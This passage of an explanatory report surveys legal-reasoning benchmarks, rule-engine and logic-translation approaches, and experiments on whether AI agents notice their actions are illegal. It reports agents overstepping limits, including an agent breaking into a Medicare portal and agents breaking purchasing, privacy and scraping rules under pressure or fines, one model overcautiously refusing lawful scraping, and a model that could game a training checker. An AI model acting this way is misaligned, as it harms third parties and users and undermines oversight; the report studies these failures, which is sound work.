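LegalBench, from 2023, covers much more law in less depth. Its 162 tasks fall into six types: spotting legal issues, recalling rules, applying rules, predicting the conclusion, interpreting texts and recognising the purpose of a legal argument. Most of the questions are short. A typical one is whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue.

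The 2025 workshop proceedings from Lawfare put GPT-5 almost twenty percentage points ahead of GPT-3.5. On Vals AI's October 2026 *LegalBench* leaderboard, GPT-3.5 scores 64.4 percent and GPT-5 scores 86.0, a gap of nearly 22 points. Progress has slowed since GPT-5's release in August 2025. The leader, Claude Fable 5, scores 88.6 percent, only 2.6 points above GPT-5, and 43 models score above 84.

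Flawed questions may explain part of this ceiling. One question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers notice of a new lawsuit. Rule 5, which covers later filings, counts as wrong, even though Vals AI acknowledges that both rules deal with notice.

A model's answers can also depend more on the format of the prompt than on the law. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) asked GPT-5.4 about promises not to sue. With LegalBench's standard prompt, which includes a few solved examples, the model answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions. It got 54 percent right on the half of the questions used for scoring. Without the solved examples, it got 93 percent right.

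Law-school exams set longer problems. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, according to Lawfare, and GPT-4's grades in 2023 ranged from C-minus in criminal law to B in tax. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades. However, exam candidates know there are legal issues to find because professors put them there on purpose, while someone reading an ordinary business plan has no such hint.

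### Longer legal work

Newer tests are closer to a lawyer's job, and models do much worse on them. For Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, practising lawyers wrote research questions and listed the elements a correct answer must contain, about nine on average. The models can search case law and the web for up to three hours. In August 2026 the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, scored 91 percent of the available points, but only 55 percent of its answers contained every required element.

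The lower figure is more relevant to a legality check, because an answer can cover eight points correctly and omit the one that makes the plan unlawful. Every model scored 6 to 17 points lower on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as courts that disagree. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were only slightly harder than average. This is a better result than in the Chinese old-law cases, perhaps because these models could look up the law.

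In May 2026 the legal software company Harvey published a test made up of complete work assignments, each with an instruction and the client's papers (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). One task is to find every clause in a company's contracts that a takeover would trigger and write a report for the buyer. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a version with 120 unpublished tasks in 24 areas of practice. In November 2026 the leading system on that version, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94 percent of the individual criteria but fully passed only 21 percent of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Argon led a similar test, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, that month with 27 percent.

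These pass rates show that a model can score 88 percent on short questions and still be far from finishing a piece of legal work without gaps. The systems don't necessarily get the law wrong in the three out of four tasks they fail. A task can fail because the report omits a minor clause, and lawyers might miss some of the same points.

### Exceptions to exceptions

The daily driving limit is nine hours, but a driver may extend it to ten unless the week already has two extended days. A model that ignores the extension will wrongly flag a lawful ten-hour day, while one that allows the extension but ignores its weekly cap will miss the violation when a driver extends a third day.

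Simpson and colleagues tested how well models follow chains like this one in a July 2026 study from Aethis, the company that built the rule engine they compare the models with. On one test, which uses an invented statute on who may crew a spacecraft, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right in March 2026. In all seven errors, the model rejected people who were eligible. When the researchers repeated those cases ten times each, it got all 70 attempts wrong.

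With a new instruction to consider each exemption independently, the model wrongly rejected only four people but wrongly approved twenty. In a legality check, the equivalent change would prevent a few false alarms but cause many missed violations.

In April the model got 67 of the 68 cases right with the original prompt, although its name and version had not changed. A firm that had tested its legality check in March would have been running a different system a month later without knowing it. This change improved the model's accuracy, but another could reduce it.

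Aethis's engine cannot read a story by itself. A language model first extracts the facts, and the engine then combines them according to rules that another language model wrote in advance. On LegalBench questions about hearsay (roughly, an out-of-court statement that someone offers as proof that what it asserts is true), the results were:

| System | Correct out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Rule engine, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracting the facts | 45 |
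| GPT-5.4 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 |

This comparison is weaker evidence for rule engines than it looks. The researchers chose the hearsay task because it suited their engine, and they saw the test questions while refining its instructions. With only 47 questions, the gap between the engine and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. The task also requires a system to combine several conditions rather than follow a chain of exceptions, so we can learn little from it about the failure in the spacecraft test.

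The engine helps a better model less. On the full set of 94 hearsay questions, it raised Sonnet's accuracy from 77 to 90 percent but Opus's only from 83 to 86. On six other LegalBench tasks the researchers picked at random, the engine's average lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance.

The engine got all 225 of the company's own scenarios right, but that result shows even less about its accuracy. For at least one group of scenarios, a program calculated the expected answers from the same formula that the rules express. A perfect score on that group shows that the engine applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules state the law correctly.

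### Freedom of expression in Strasbourg

A model can also predict a court's decision correctly for poor reasons. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 recent European Court of Human Rights cases about alleged violations of the right to freedom of expression. In its four-step test, the Court considers whether the state interfered with that freedom and whether the interference had a basis in law, served a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.

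The researchers used three kinds of prompt. One specified no method, one contained an expert's description of the four steps, and one had the model work out the method from the Court's official guide. On the 22 cases that people also evaluated, the model predicted the outcome correctly 77 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for always answering "violation".

Three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the Court's and rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly it dealt with each step. The average ratings were fairly high, between 3.95 and 4.45. The expert's prompt produced the highest-rated reasoning but no better predictions, and reasoning was rated almost as highly when the prediction was wrong (4.20) as when it was right (4.27).

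The ratings can leave out details of how the model reasoned, as in a case about a prisoner in Turkey. Prison authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to him or her. The Court accepted this as proportionate because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. The model discussed proportionality but not the difficulty of checking the pages. It also hedged on whether the interference had a legal basis. The parties had not disputed this, but the model had no access to their submissions.

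The study covered only 22 cases, and just five ended without a violation, so it had little chance of detecting skill at telling the two outcomes apart. The students' ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale, which makes any link between reasoning and accuracy hard to see. Still, the result gives some reason not to trust a legality check just because its explanation reads well.

Three language models also graded the same reasoning. The models agreed with each other more than the students did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average. Vals AI also uses a language model to grade answers to its research questions, but that model checks for specific required elements, which is easier than judging overall quality.

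### Invented citations

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Legal publishers then sold research tools that look up real documents before answering, and some advertised that their tools would not invent cases. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several of these tools in 2024. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions, depending on the tool. Many of these answers cited a real case that did not support the claim, so the rate of wholly invented cases was lower.

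The best systems now fabricate much less. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis counted about three material hallucinations per hundred tasks for Astra for Law 6.2. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because it covers every kind of serious fabrication and the tasks come with the relevant documents. In the Strasbourg cases, GPT-5.4 never cited a nonexistent paragraph, but it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, while the Court cited about 13.

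Misused sources are harder to catch than invented ones. An ordinary program can check whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out that it doesn't contain the exception a plan depends on. In the comparison of China, California and Germany, models that reached the right conclusion often cited the wrong provision for it.

### Translating law into logic

Hybrid systems give the language model less to do. In outline they work like this:

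1. A language model translates the law and the facts into a logic program.
2. A solver, such as Prolog, runs the program and derives the answer.
3. A person or a second model checks the translation.

Unlike a language model's written reasoning, the solver can be relied on not to make arithmetic errors or skip an exception partway through, and people can check its steps, as they can with the Nationality Act program.

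In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested several versions of a system that uses a language model to write programs for SARA's 100 tax calculations. If a program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, the system left the case to a human expert. In some versions, GPT-5 wrote two programs independently, and the system answered only if their results matched. In others, people had already translated the law, so GPT-5 translated only the facts and could consult five similar cases with correct translations.

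| GPT-5's method | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Translates law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Translates law and facts twice | 31 | 5 | 64 |
| Translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| Translates facts only, twice | 84 | 6 | 10 |

When GPT-5 translated everything, about one in five of the programs that ran gave the wrong answer. Writing two programs helped, but both were wrong in 5 of the 36 cases where they agreed, so two attempts by the same model can share the same misunderstanding.

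The best results relied on people translating the law by hand. In the system with the fewest errors, GPT-4.1 calculated the tax itself and also translated the facts for the solver, and the system answered only when the two results matched. It answered 47 of 100 cases, all correctly, and declined the other 53. With so few answers, the true error rate on the cases it answers could still be as high as about 6 percent.

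Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what mistakes would cost. They counted a refusal as $270, the average American's expense for filing a tax return, and a wrong answer as the overpaid tax or the penalty for a large underpayment. With the hand-translated law, GPT-5's errors and refusals cost an average of about $16 per return. This estimate doesn't measure legality, because it counts an underpayment of less than $5,000 as costing nothing even though the return is still wrong.

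Kordjamshidi and colleagues found that all twelve models they tested did better at calculating tax with Prolog and the hand-written rules than alone, with GPT-4o's score rising from 10 to 82 percent. On the yes-or-no questions, however, all twelve did better alone. A program is useful for long calculations, but it can fail because of a translation detail that would not affect a model reading ordinary English.

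Other tests are scored more leniently. In *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) had several language-model agents build the formal rules and apply them with a solver. Their best system scored 87.5 percent on SARA's calculations, but any answer within 10 percent of the correct tax counted as right.

### A correct proof from the wrong rule

Suppose the haulage firm plans four weeks of 40, 50, 50 and 40 hours of driving. A language model translates the fortnightly limit as follows:

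```
lawful if
    week1 + week2 <= 90 and
    week3 + week4 <= 90
```

Both sums are exactly 90, so the solver proves that the plan is lawful. The proof is valid, but the plan is unlawful because the second and third weeks total 100 hours. The model divided the month into two fortnights, whereas the Regulation covers every pair of consecutive weeks.

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call the difference between the law and its formal version the *specification gap*. A solver cannot detect this gap because it receives only the formal version. A second model might, but it could easily accept "each fortnight must stay within 90 hours" as a fair summary of the rule. The most reliable check is a set of cases with known answers, but it will catch this error only if it includes a case in which the heavy weeks fall in the middle.

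The risk is worse than for an ordinary wrong answer, because people tend to trust a proof. But once someone finds and corrects a mistake in the program, such as the line about fortnights, every later check uses the corrected version. A language model that rereads the Regulation for every check may make a new mistake each time.

### Policy checkers and verified law as a teacher

Companies already sell tools that work this way. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate a customer's written policy, such as its rules on refunds, into logic. The customer's staff review the rules, and a solver then tests whether a chatbot's answers agree with them. Samuel Bayless and colleagues reported in 2025 that a system of this type reached 99 percent soundness in tests that did not cover law, meaning it was almost always right when it certified a statement as valid. It achieved this by having models translate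 each text several times and using a solver to compare the versions. Such a cautious system can still raise many false alarms.

Aethis is trying its engine in British immigration cases. The engine assesses whether applicants qualify, but solicitors review its assessments and make the decisions.

Translating statutes is harder than translating a refund policy. Heydari and Leowald cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, the programming language for statutes, and 88.8 percent of its code was syntactically valid. Valid code only has to follow the language's grammar, so the mistaken fortnight rule would also count as valid. They also cite research on insurance contracts in which having models translate with human guidance worked better than ordinary prompting, but translation without guidance often worked worse.

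Heydari and Leowald propose using verification to train models as well as to check them. Developers have trained models in mathematics by using a proof checker to accept or reject their attempts, but law has lacked an equivalent. In their design, a model writes several translations of the same provision, and a small checking program scores each one. A translation gets full marks if it is well formed and passes a set of test cases, partial marks if it is well formed but fails some tests, and no marks otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to produce translations like those that score better than the rest of their group.

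Heydari and Leowald have not tested the design, and their claim that a model could not game the checker is too strong. A checker in mathematics usually tests whether a proof of a fixed statement is valid, but in law the model writes the rule itself, and the checker can compare it only with the tests that someone supplies. If no test had heavy weeks in the middle, the fortnight rule would pass them all, and training would make the same misreading more common. Heydari and Leowald propose further safeguards, such as translating the program back into ordinary language and sending uncertain cases to experts, but these again depend on judgment.

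In one of their examples, which concerns legal deadlines in Germany, their checker would prove that a calculated deadline never falls before the event that starts the time limit. That test is useful, but a program that made every deadline a week late would pass it.

They promise less for vague terms. Their checker would confirm that an argument about the US Congress's power over interstate commerce covers all five factors that courts consider, in the right order. The language model would still have to judge whether a particular activity is "economic", which is one of the factors. Because GPT-5.4 already covered nearly all the steps in the Strasbourg cases, this check would have fixed few of its mistakes there.

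### What the tests supply

Each of these tests gives the model something it would otherwise have to work out for itself. SARA provides the facts, the question and the relevant law, with the ambiguities already removed. The Strasbourg experiment specified the right at issue and gave the facts as the Court had established them after hearing both sides. In Vals AI's research test, the model has to find the law itself, but lawyers wrote the questions and provided the facts.

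One of those questions concerns a haulier in Virginia that leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt before it can repair them. The haulier has stopped paying, and the model has to determine whether the law allows this. It does not, because this is a "finance lease", under which the customer must keep paying even if the equipment breaks. The lease qualifies as one partly because the finance company gave the haulier a copy of its purchase contract before the haulier signed. The lawyer who wrote the question included that detail because they knew it mattered.

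Now suppose the haulier tells an AI agent to reduce costs this month. The agent finds two payments for trailers that are out of use and plans to stop them, along with making thirty other savings. Nobody has asked whether the haulier may stop paying, so the agent has to recognise that stopping these payments, unlike cancelling a magazine subscription, needs a legal check. It then has to find out whether anyone sent a copy of the purchase contract two years ago. It also has to forecast what will happen if the payments stop, such as the finance company repossessing the trailers.

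A model could score 100 percent on SARA and LegalBench and still fail to foresee that a real plan would be unlawful, because these tests don't measure whether it would recognise the legal question in the first place. High scores are nevertheless necessary for a good legality check, since a model that cannot apply a statute to a paragraph of clear facts has little chance with a real plan.

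## Do AI agents notice when their own actions would be illegal?

Suppose the haulage firm hands its scheduling to an AI agent, and the agent books a driver for 50 hours in each of two consecutive weeks. The agent may have no information about the law that limits drivers to 90 hours a fortnight. It may have the limit but miss the breach because it never adds the two weeks together. Or it may add them, identify the breach, and book the driver anyway because a customer is waiting. Only the first two are failures of foresight. In the third case the legality check worked and the agent ignored the result, so a more accurate check would not help.

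"Knowing" here just means that the model can state the rule when someone asks, which a test of legal knowledge can measure.

The booking looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to change something and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it:

| Change | Agent does not know the rule | Agent does not see that it applies | Agent acts anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the text of the rule | fewer violations | little change | little change |
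| Tell the agent to check | little change | fewer violations | little change |
| Change the penalty or the pressure | little change | little change | more or fewer violations |

In real experiments, supplying the text of a rule also draws the agent's attention to it. Telling an agent to check whether an action is legal suggests that the user wants a lawful result, which may sway an agent that would otherwise have gone ahead. Researchers can show the same booking to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it is lawful. If the copy classifies it as unlawful, the model was capable of recognizing the problem, but the agent may still have overlooked or ignored it. The agent's written reasoning can help show which happened, but it is not conclusive.

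### Ordinary requests under EU law

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether agents break EU law when nobody asks them to. The researchers gave each agent routine work at an imaginary European organisation in one of six areas: data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct. Agents act through tool calls, which are commands they send to other software. The agent could carry out every request lawfully or unlawfully, depending on the settings it chose for these commands. In an invented example, an agent sending a newsletter might include or exclude customers who have withdrawn their consent.

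The researchers wrote 60 requests, expanded them to 600 with reworded versions, and ran each one ten times. A program compared the agent's settings with a list of unlawful values, each backed by a citation to legislation. A run counted as unlawful if it had even one unlawful setting.

The best of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in about 50 percent, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38 percent. Larger models were not reliably better, and the smallest of the three Qwen models did best among them. The margins of error were around plus or minus eight or nine points, so much of the ranking could be due to chance.

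Lichkovski and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant legislation and told it to comply. Its score hardly changed. This suggests that the agent's main problem was failing to connect the rules with the setting, or giving them too little weight, rather than not knowing them. But they tried this with only one model, and the margins of error were wide enough to hide a modest improvement.

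The scoring may also have missed some good behaviour. The researchers discarded any run in which the agent did not use the relevant tool, which left only about 30 percent of runs in the worst category. They attribute this to the reworded requests, which were of lower quality than the originals, but they would also have discarded runs in which the agent spotted the legal problem and declined to act. They looked only at the agent's first response, so they did not test a sequence of steps that depend on each other. All seven models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

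### Choosing a photograph

Newer models still overlook the law when nobody mentions it. In *Copyright-Bench* (2026), Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt had 11 models choose a picture for a company's website, merchandise or pitch to investors. Of the 200 available photographs, half were in the public domain and half were copyrighted stock photographs. The researchers matched them in pairs that looked equally good, so an agent had to open a picture's attached information to learn its copyright status. The agent could always complete the task with a public-domain picture.

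They worded the request in four ways. This table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent chose a copyrighted picture, averaged over the three tasks:

| | Plain request | Reminder to respect copyright | "I need this ASAP" | In a hurry, and "Don't worry about licenses" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 | 11 | 40 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 10 | 42 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 13 | 43 | 26 |
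| Llama 4 Scout | 50 | 25 | 54 | 66 |
| People | 36 | 2 | 36 | 48 |

Picking at random would score 50 percent. With a plain request, the leading models scored only 10 to 12 points higher, and Llama 4 Scout did no better than chance. The reminder greatly improved every model's score, so they could evidently check a picture's status but often didn't unless reminded.

The instruction in the last column, "Don't worry about licenses," gives the agent permission to break the rule but also mentions the rule. The seven proprietary models chose copyrighted pictures less often than after a plain request, probably because the word "licenses" made them check. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, chose copyrighted pictures more often, as people did, so the permission seems to have affected them more than the mention of the rule. The agents completed over 98 percent of the tasks, so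 the proprietary models were not just refusing a suspicious request.

Hui and colleagues also examined the records of 100 violations by three of the models. In about 45 of them, the agent never opened the copyright information. In about 25, it read the information and then overrode it or lost track of it. In some of these, it assumed that the user had bought the rights because the picture was in the project folder. In only about 10 did it acknowledge the risk and put the user's wishes first. The remaining 20 or so varied, and in some the agent referred to files that did not exist.

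The assumption about the folder has some basis, because companies buy stock photographs and a copyright notice does not show that the user lacks a licence. In a real office, some of these choices would have been lawful.

### Reading the rules and scraping anyway

An agent can also look up the rules and still get them wrong. In November 2026 Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, told six models to scrape (automatically copy) the front pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping, either in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch. The table gives the percentage of these sites that three of the models left alone:

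| | Plain request | Links to the rules | Text of the rules | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 0 | 42 | 84 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 0 | 17 | 75 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 0 | 14 | 74 | 12 |

When GPT-5.2 received links to the rules, it opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83 percent of the time. It still scraped 86 percent of the sites that prohibited scraping.

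The researchers sampled 1,260 violations to find out why they happened. The agents gave a reason in fewer than half of them (535). In 70 percent of those 535, the agent had read robots.txt, found no ban and disregarded the terms of service. This mattered because 1,024 of the sites banned scraping only in their terms. In another 18.5 percent, the agent misread the terms as allowing scraping, and in fewer than 1 percent it treated them as not legally binding. Most of the stated reasons were therefore mistakes about what the rules say.

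Scraping a site against its terms is not always illegal. In 2022 a US appeals court held that scraping publicly available pages probably does not violate the federal anti-hacking law, though a lower court later found that the scraping company in that case had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Terms also may not bind a visitor who never agreed to them. The experiment therefore measures how well agents follow a site's stated rules, which is close to, but not the same as, how well they follow the law.

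Leaving a prohibited site alone shows good judgment only if the agent also scrapes the sites that allow it. When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused to scrape 98.5 percent of the sites that did not prohibit it, so it was reacting to the wording of the request rather than the sites' rules. When given the text of the rules, Claude left alone 84 percent of the prohibited sites and only 8 percent of the others. People given a plain request declined to scrape 49 percent of the prohibited sites and 39 percent of the others, so they were more cautious than the models but hardly distinguished between the two kinds of site. Imperial and colleagues found that people improved when they read the terms.

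### When a fine becomes a price

In some experiments, agents mention a rule but still break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An employee wanted toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver. The assistant's instructions said that state regulation now required suppliers to have this certificate for purchases over $1,000.

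With that wording and no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. The researchers then told the models that the fine was $2,400 and that the company was unlikely to be caught. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent and Gemma 4's from 100 to 48 percent, though five models stayed at 100 percent. When the fine was large and likely, Gemini 3 Flash went back to 100 percent.

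Mentioning a fine draws attention to the rule and should have increased compliance, so a failure to notice the rule cannot explain this drop. The agents seem to have weighed a certain saving of $2,400 against a small chance of losing the same amount. The researchers compare this to a well-known study in which parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine.

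Information about other companies had a similarly large effect. In a version with a small fine and a neutral description of the regulation, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time. Under the same rule, it complied 92 percent of the time when told that another company's agent had been fined.

Deadlines caused the largest drop. With the same neutral description and small fine, every model fell to 9 percent or less when the request was urgent. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request" restored Qwen 3.5 Flash to 100 percent but left DeepSeek V3.2 at zero.

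Across all the experiments, the agents mentioned the regulation in the text accompanying 96 percent of their 6,743 violations. This is good evidence that they had not forgotten it, but weaker evidence that they recognised their choice as illegal, because some mentioned the rule without discussing the conflict.

Some of the "violations" may not have been violations either. The neutral description mentioned that the state had enacted a regulation but contained no command, and a third wording described using certified suppliers as "not mandatory". Okamoto and colleagues report overall compliance between 43.5 and 89.5 percent, depending on the model, but these averages include the third wording, under which an uncertified supplier was apparently allowed. The results with the compulsory wording are the best evidence that agents sometimes see a rule and break it. Most of the models were open-weight,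 and the two proprietary models were fast, cheap versions, so the strongest agents of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Pressure and divided work

Companies often have several agents share a job, which creates another way to miss a violation. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented MAC-Bench, a test of agents in simulated workplaces with databases, files and other software. Its 847 rules come from European and Chinese data protection law, the EU's AI Act and technical security standards. Language models turned these rules into 4,128 scenarios in which breaking a rule made the task easier. Every agent received a charter requiring it to comply. An automatic auditor then reviewed the log of everything the agents had done.

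Without pressure, the six models in one comparison followed between 94 and 99 percent of the rules, weighted by severity. GPT-5's compliance fell from 99 to 40 percent when the request appeared to come from a senior executive, and to 62.5 percent under a tight deadline. The models could evidently follow the rules, so lack of knowledge does not explain the drop. Pressure might make agents willing to break a rule, or it might distract them from the rule, and we can't tell which from a log of their actions.

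The way the agents divided the work also mattered. These are GPT-4o's results when the request came from a senior executive and was urgent:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed (%) | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that reasons before each step | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| Agents that debate decisions | 89.1 | 70.3 |
| Agents with fixed roles and procedures | 91.8 | 65.7 |
| A coordinator that delegates to other agents | 96.8 | 38.5 |

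The researchers suggest that under a coordinator, each agent concentrates on its own part and none keeps track of the whole plan. For example, one agent might write a database query without knowing that another will email the results to an outside company. Each agent could honestly judge its own step lawful even though the combined plan was unlawful. This would be a failure of foresight, and the remedy would be to check the combined plan. The comparison does not prove this explanation, because the arrangements also differed in other ways.

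All twelve models in the main comparison used the coordinator. GPT-5 completed 98 percent of tasks with 35 percent compliance, and no model had compliance above 52 percent. Some of the rules were security standards or modelled on company policies, and an executive may be entitled to waive a company policy. But compliance was especially poor on privacy, and an executive cannot waive data protection law.

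### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government disclosed that the agent had accessed non-public files as well as public ones (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. OpenAI told the government in an email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created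 a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

An agent can break into a computer without being told to, as happened here during research into medical spending. OpenAI accepts that the access was unauthorised, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologised because its models had used government websites in ways "they were not authorised to".

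But these facts do not show whether the agent foresaw that its actions would be illegal. It might not have known that sending instructions to a public page could be a crime. It might have known the law but believed that the website was part of an exercise, as one of Anthropic's models did in a cybersecurity test. Or it might have recognised that it was breaking in and continued to get the data. Creating a test file suggests that it was finding out what it could do on the server, but that fits all three explanations. It might have taken the failed attempt at the other agency as a sign that some data was off limits, or as an ordinary technical obstacle.

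The agent's written reasoning from that night would be better evidence, especially if it discussed permission. Investigators could also restart the agent from just before the break-in, as Anthropic did with its own model, and change one thing at a time. For example, they could add a note that the server belonged to the Australian government. If the agent then stopped, it had probably misjudged the facts the first time. If it acknowledged the note and continued, a lack of foresight would not explain the break-in.

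It is not simple to say that the agent broke the law. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence for a *person* to access restricted data knowing that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, and what it knew is in dispute. Kolt and colleagues suggest holding an AI system to the rules that would apply if a human had done the same thing. This would avoid the problem of legal personhood, but the dispute over what the agent knew would remain, because a human's guilt would also depend on knowledge.

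A single incident also can't show how often this happens. OpenAI found this one in a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In many other runs, agents may have recognised a legal problem and stopped, but news outlets don't report those runs.

### Judging the whole plan first

None of these experiments had a model judge a complete plan before carrying it out. Lichkovski and colleagues scored an agent's first response, and the others scored a choice or a record of what the agent had done. The test with sabotaged tax strategies comes closer because its models judged written plans. But the researchers told the models that the question was legal and gave them all the facts, and the models did not have to act on their answers.

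A better test would use pairs of realistic plans that differ in one detail. For example, both plans might include 45 hours of driving in the first week, but one would include 45 hours in the second week and the other 46. Some plans should be unlawful only because of how their steps combine, and others only if the agent follows one branch of the plan. Lawyers would decide the right answers in advance and mark the cases where the law is unclear. The agent should have to look up some of the facts, as it would in real work.

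The researchers would then give each plan to three fresh copies of the same agent. They would ask the first whether the plan is lawful. They would ask the second to review the plan for problems, using a prompt that doesn't mention the law. They would tell the third to carry out the plan in a simulated workplace.

Suppose that, of 100 unlawful plans, the first copy recognises 90 as unlawful, the second raises the legal problem in 50, and the third refuses or corrects 45. The model then lacks the knowledge or skill to judge about 10 plans. It could judge another 40 but does not raise the legal problem unless someone brings up the law. The difference of 5 between the second and third copies may come from plans that the model would recognise as unlawful and carry out anyway. The lawful plans would show how many false alarms each copy raises.

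These numbers are invented, and the subtraction is only approximate. An agent busy with a task may notice less than one reviewing a plan, so inattention could also explain some of the last gap. To find out, the researchers could stop the third copy just before the unlawful step and ask what it expects to happen and whether that would be legal. They would have to do this in separate runs, because the question might change what the agent does next.

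## How reliable would a legality check have to be?

When unlawful plans are rare, a check can classify most plans correctly even though most of the plans it flags are lawful. Suppose a firm checks 10,000 plans, of which 100 are unlawful. The check catches 95 percent of the unlawful plans and wrongly flags 5 percent of the lawful ones. It therefore flags 95 unlawful plans, misses five, and flags 495 lawful ones, so only about 16 percent of the 590 flagged plans are unlawful.

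Such a check is still useful. A flag raises the probability that a plan is unlawful from 1 percent to 16 percent, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 1,900. But a firm that treated every flag as a verdict would abandon five lawful plans for each unlawful one. With the same error rates, the results depend heavily on how common violations are (the figures are averages):

| Unlawful plans in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed violations | Flags that are right |
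|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 50 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 0.5 | 2% |

If 1 plan in 100 is unlawful, at least half of the check's flags will be right only if it wrongly flags no more than about 1 lawful plan in 100. If 1 plan in 1,000 is unlawful, that limit falls to about 1 lawful plan in 1,000.

Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on what each error costs. If a lawyer reviews every flagged plan for €50 and always judges correctly, the reviews cost €29,500 and prevent 95 violations. The check then saves money if a violation costs more than about €310. If only 10 plans in 10,000 are unlawful, a violation has to cost more than about €2,700 for the check to save money. The firm could also choose a less sensitive setting that catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful plans. This would cut the reviews from 590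 to 179 but miss 15 more violations, so it would be cheaper than the first setting only if a violation cost less than about €1,370.

False alarms do more harm when nobody reviews them. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud. Many of them lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered. False alarms can also affect some groups more than others. Lawfare's workshop proceedings warn that an AI agent might learn that men commit more violent crime, and then refuse a man's request that it would have granted if a woman had made it.

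A legality check is also hard to test when violations are rare. If it catches 59 unlawful plans in a row, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of such plans. But if 1 plan in 100 is unlawful, lawyers would have to examine about 6,000 ordinary plans to find 59 unlawful ones.

### A limit on the probability of lawbreaking

The forum contributor who raised the question in 2020 suggested letting a machine take an action only if the probability that the action would break any law was below a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. The limit could vary by law, depending on the penalties. The contributor preferred a small limit to a complete ban on risk because the surest way to avoid ever breaking the law is to do nothing.

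Even so, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would prevent a lot of useful action. The haulage firm could plan a week of about 53.7 hours if it accepted a 1 percent risk of exceeding 56, but only about 52.3 hours under this limit. Where the law is vague, even careful planning may not meet the limit, because if one judge in a hundred would find a plan unlawful, the risk is already 100 times the limit.

A commenter on O'Keefe's 2022 posts suggested that a machine should not even consider an action with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, just as a chess program does not consider illegal moves. American heavy trucks are involved in more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so this rule would forbid a 100-mile delivery by truck.

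A limit on each action can also be too lax, because small risks add up. A machine that takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking the law, has a 63 percent chance of breaking it at least once. Applying the same limit to a whole year's work would avoid this, but it would rule out nearly every business.

The machine's probabilities also have to be accurate. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approved plans are unlawful, testers would need to examine about 30,000 approved plans and find no violations.

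### Asking a legal adviser

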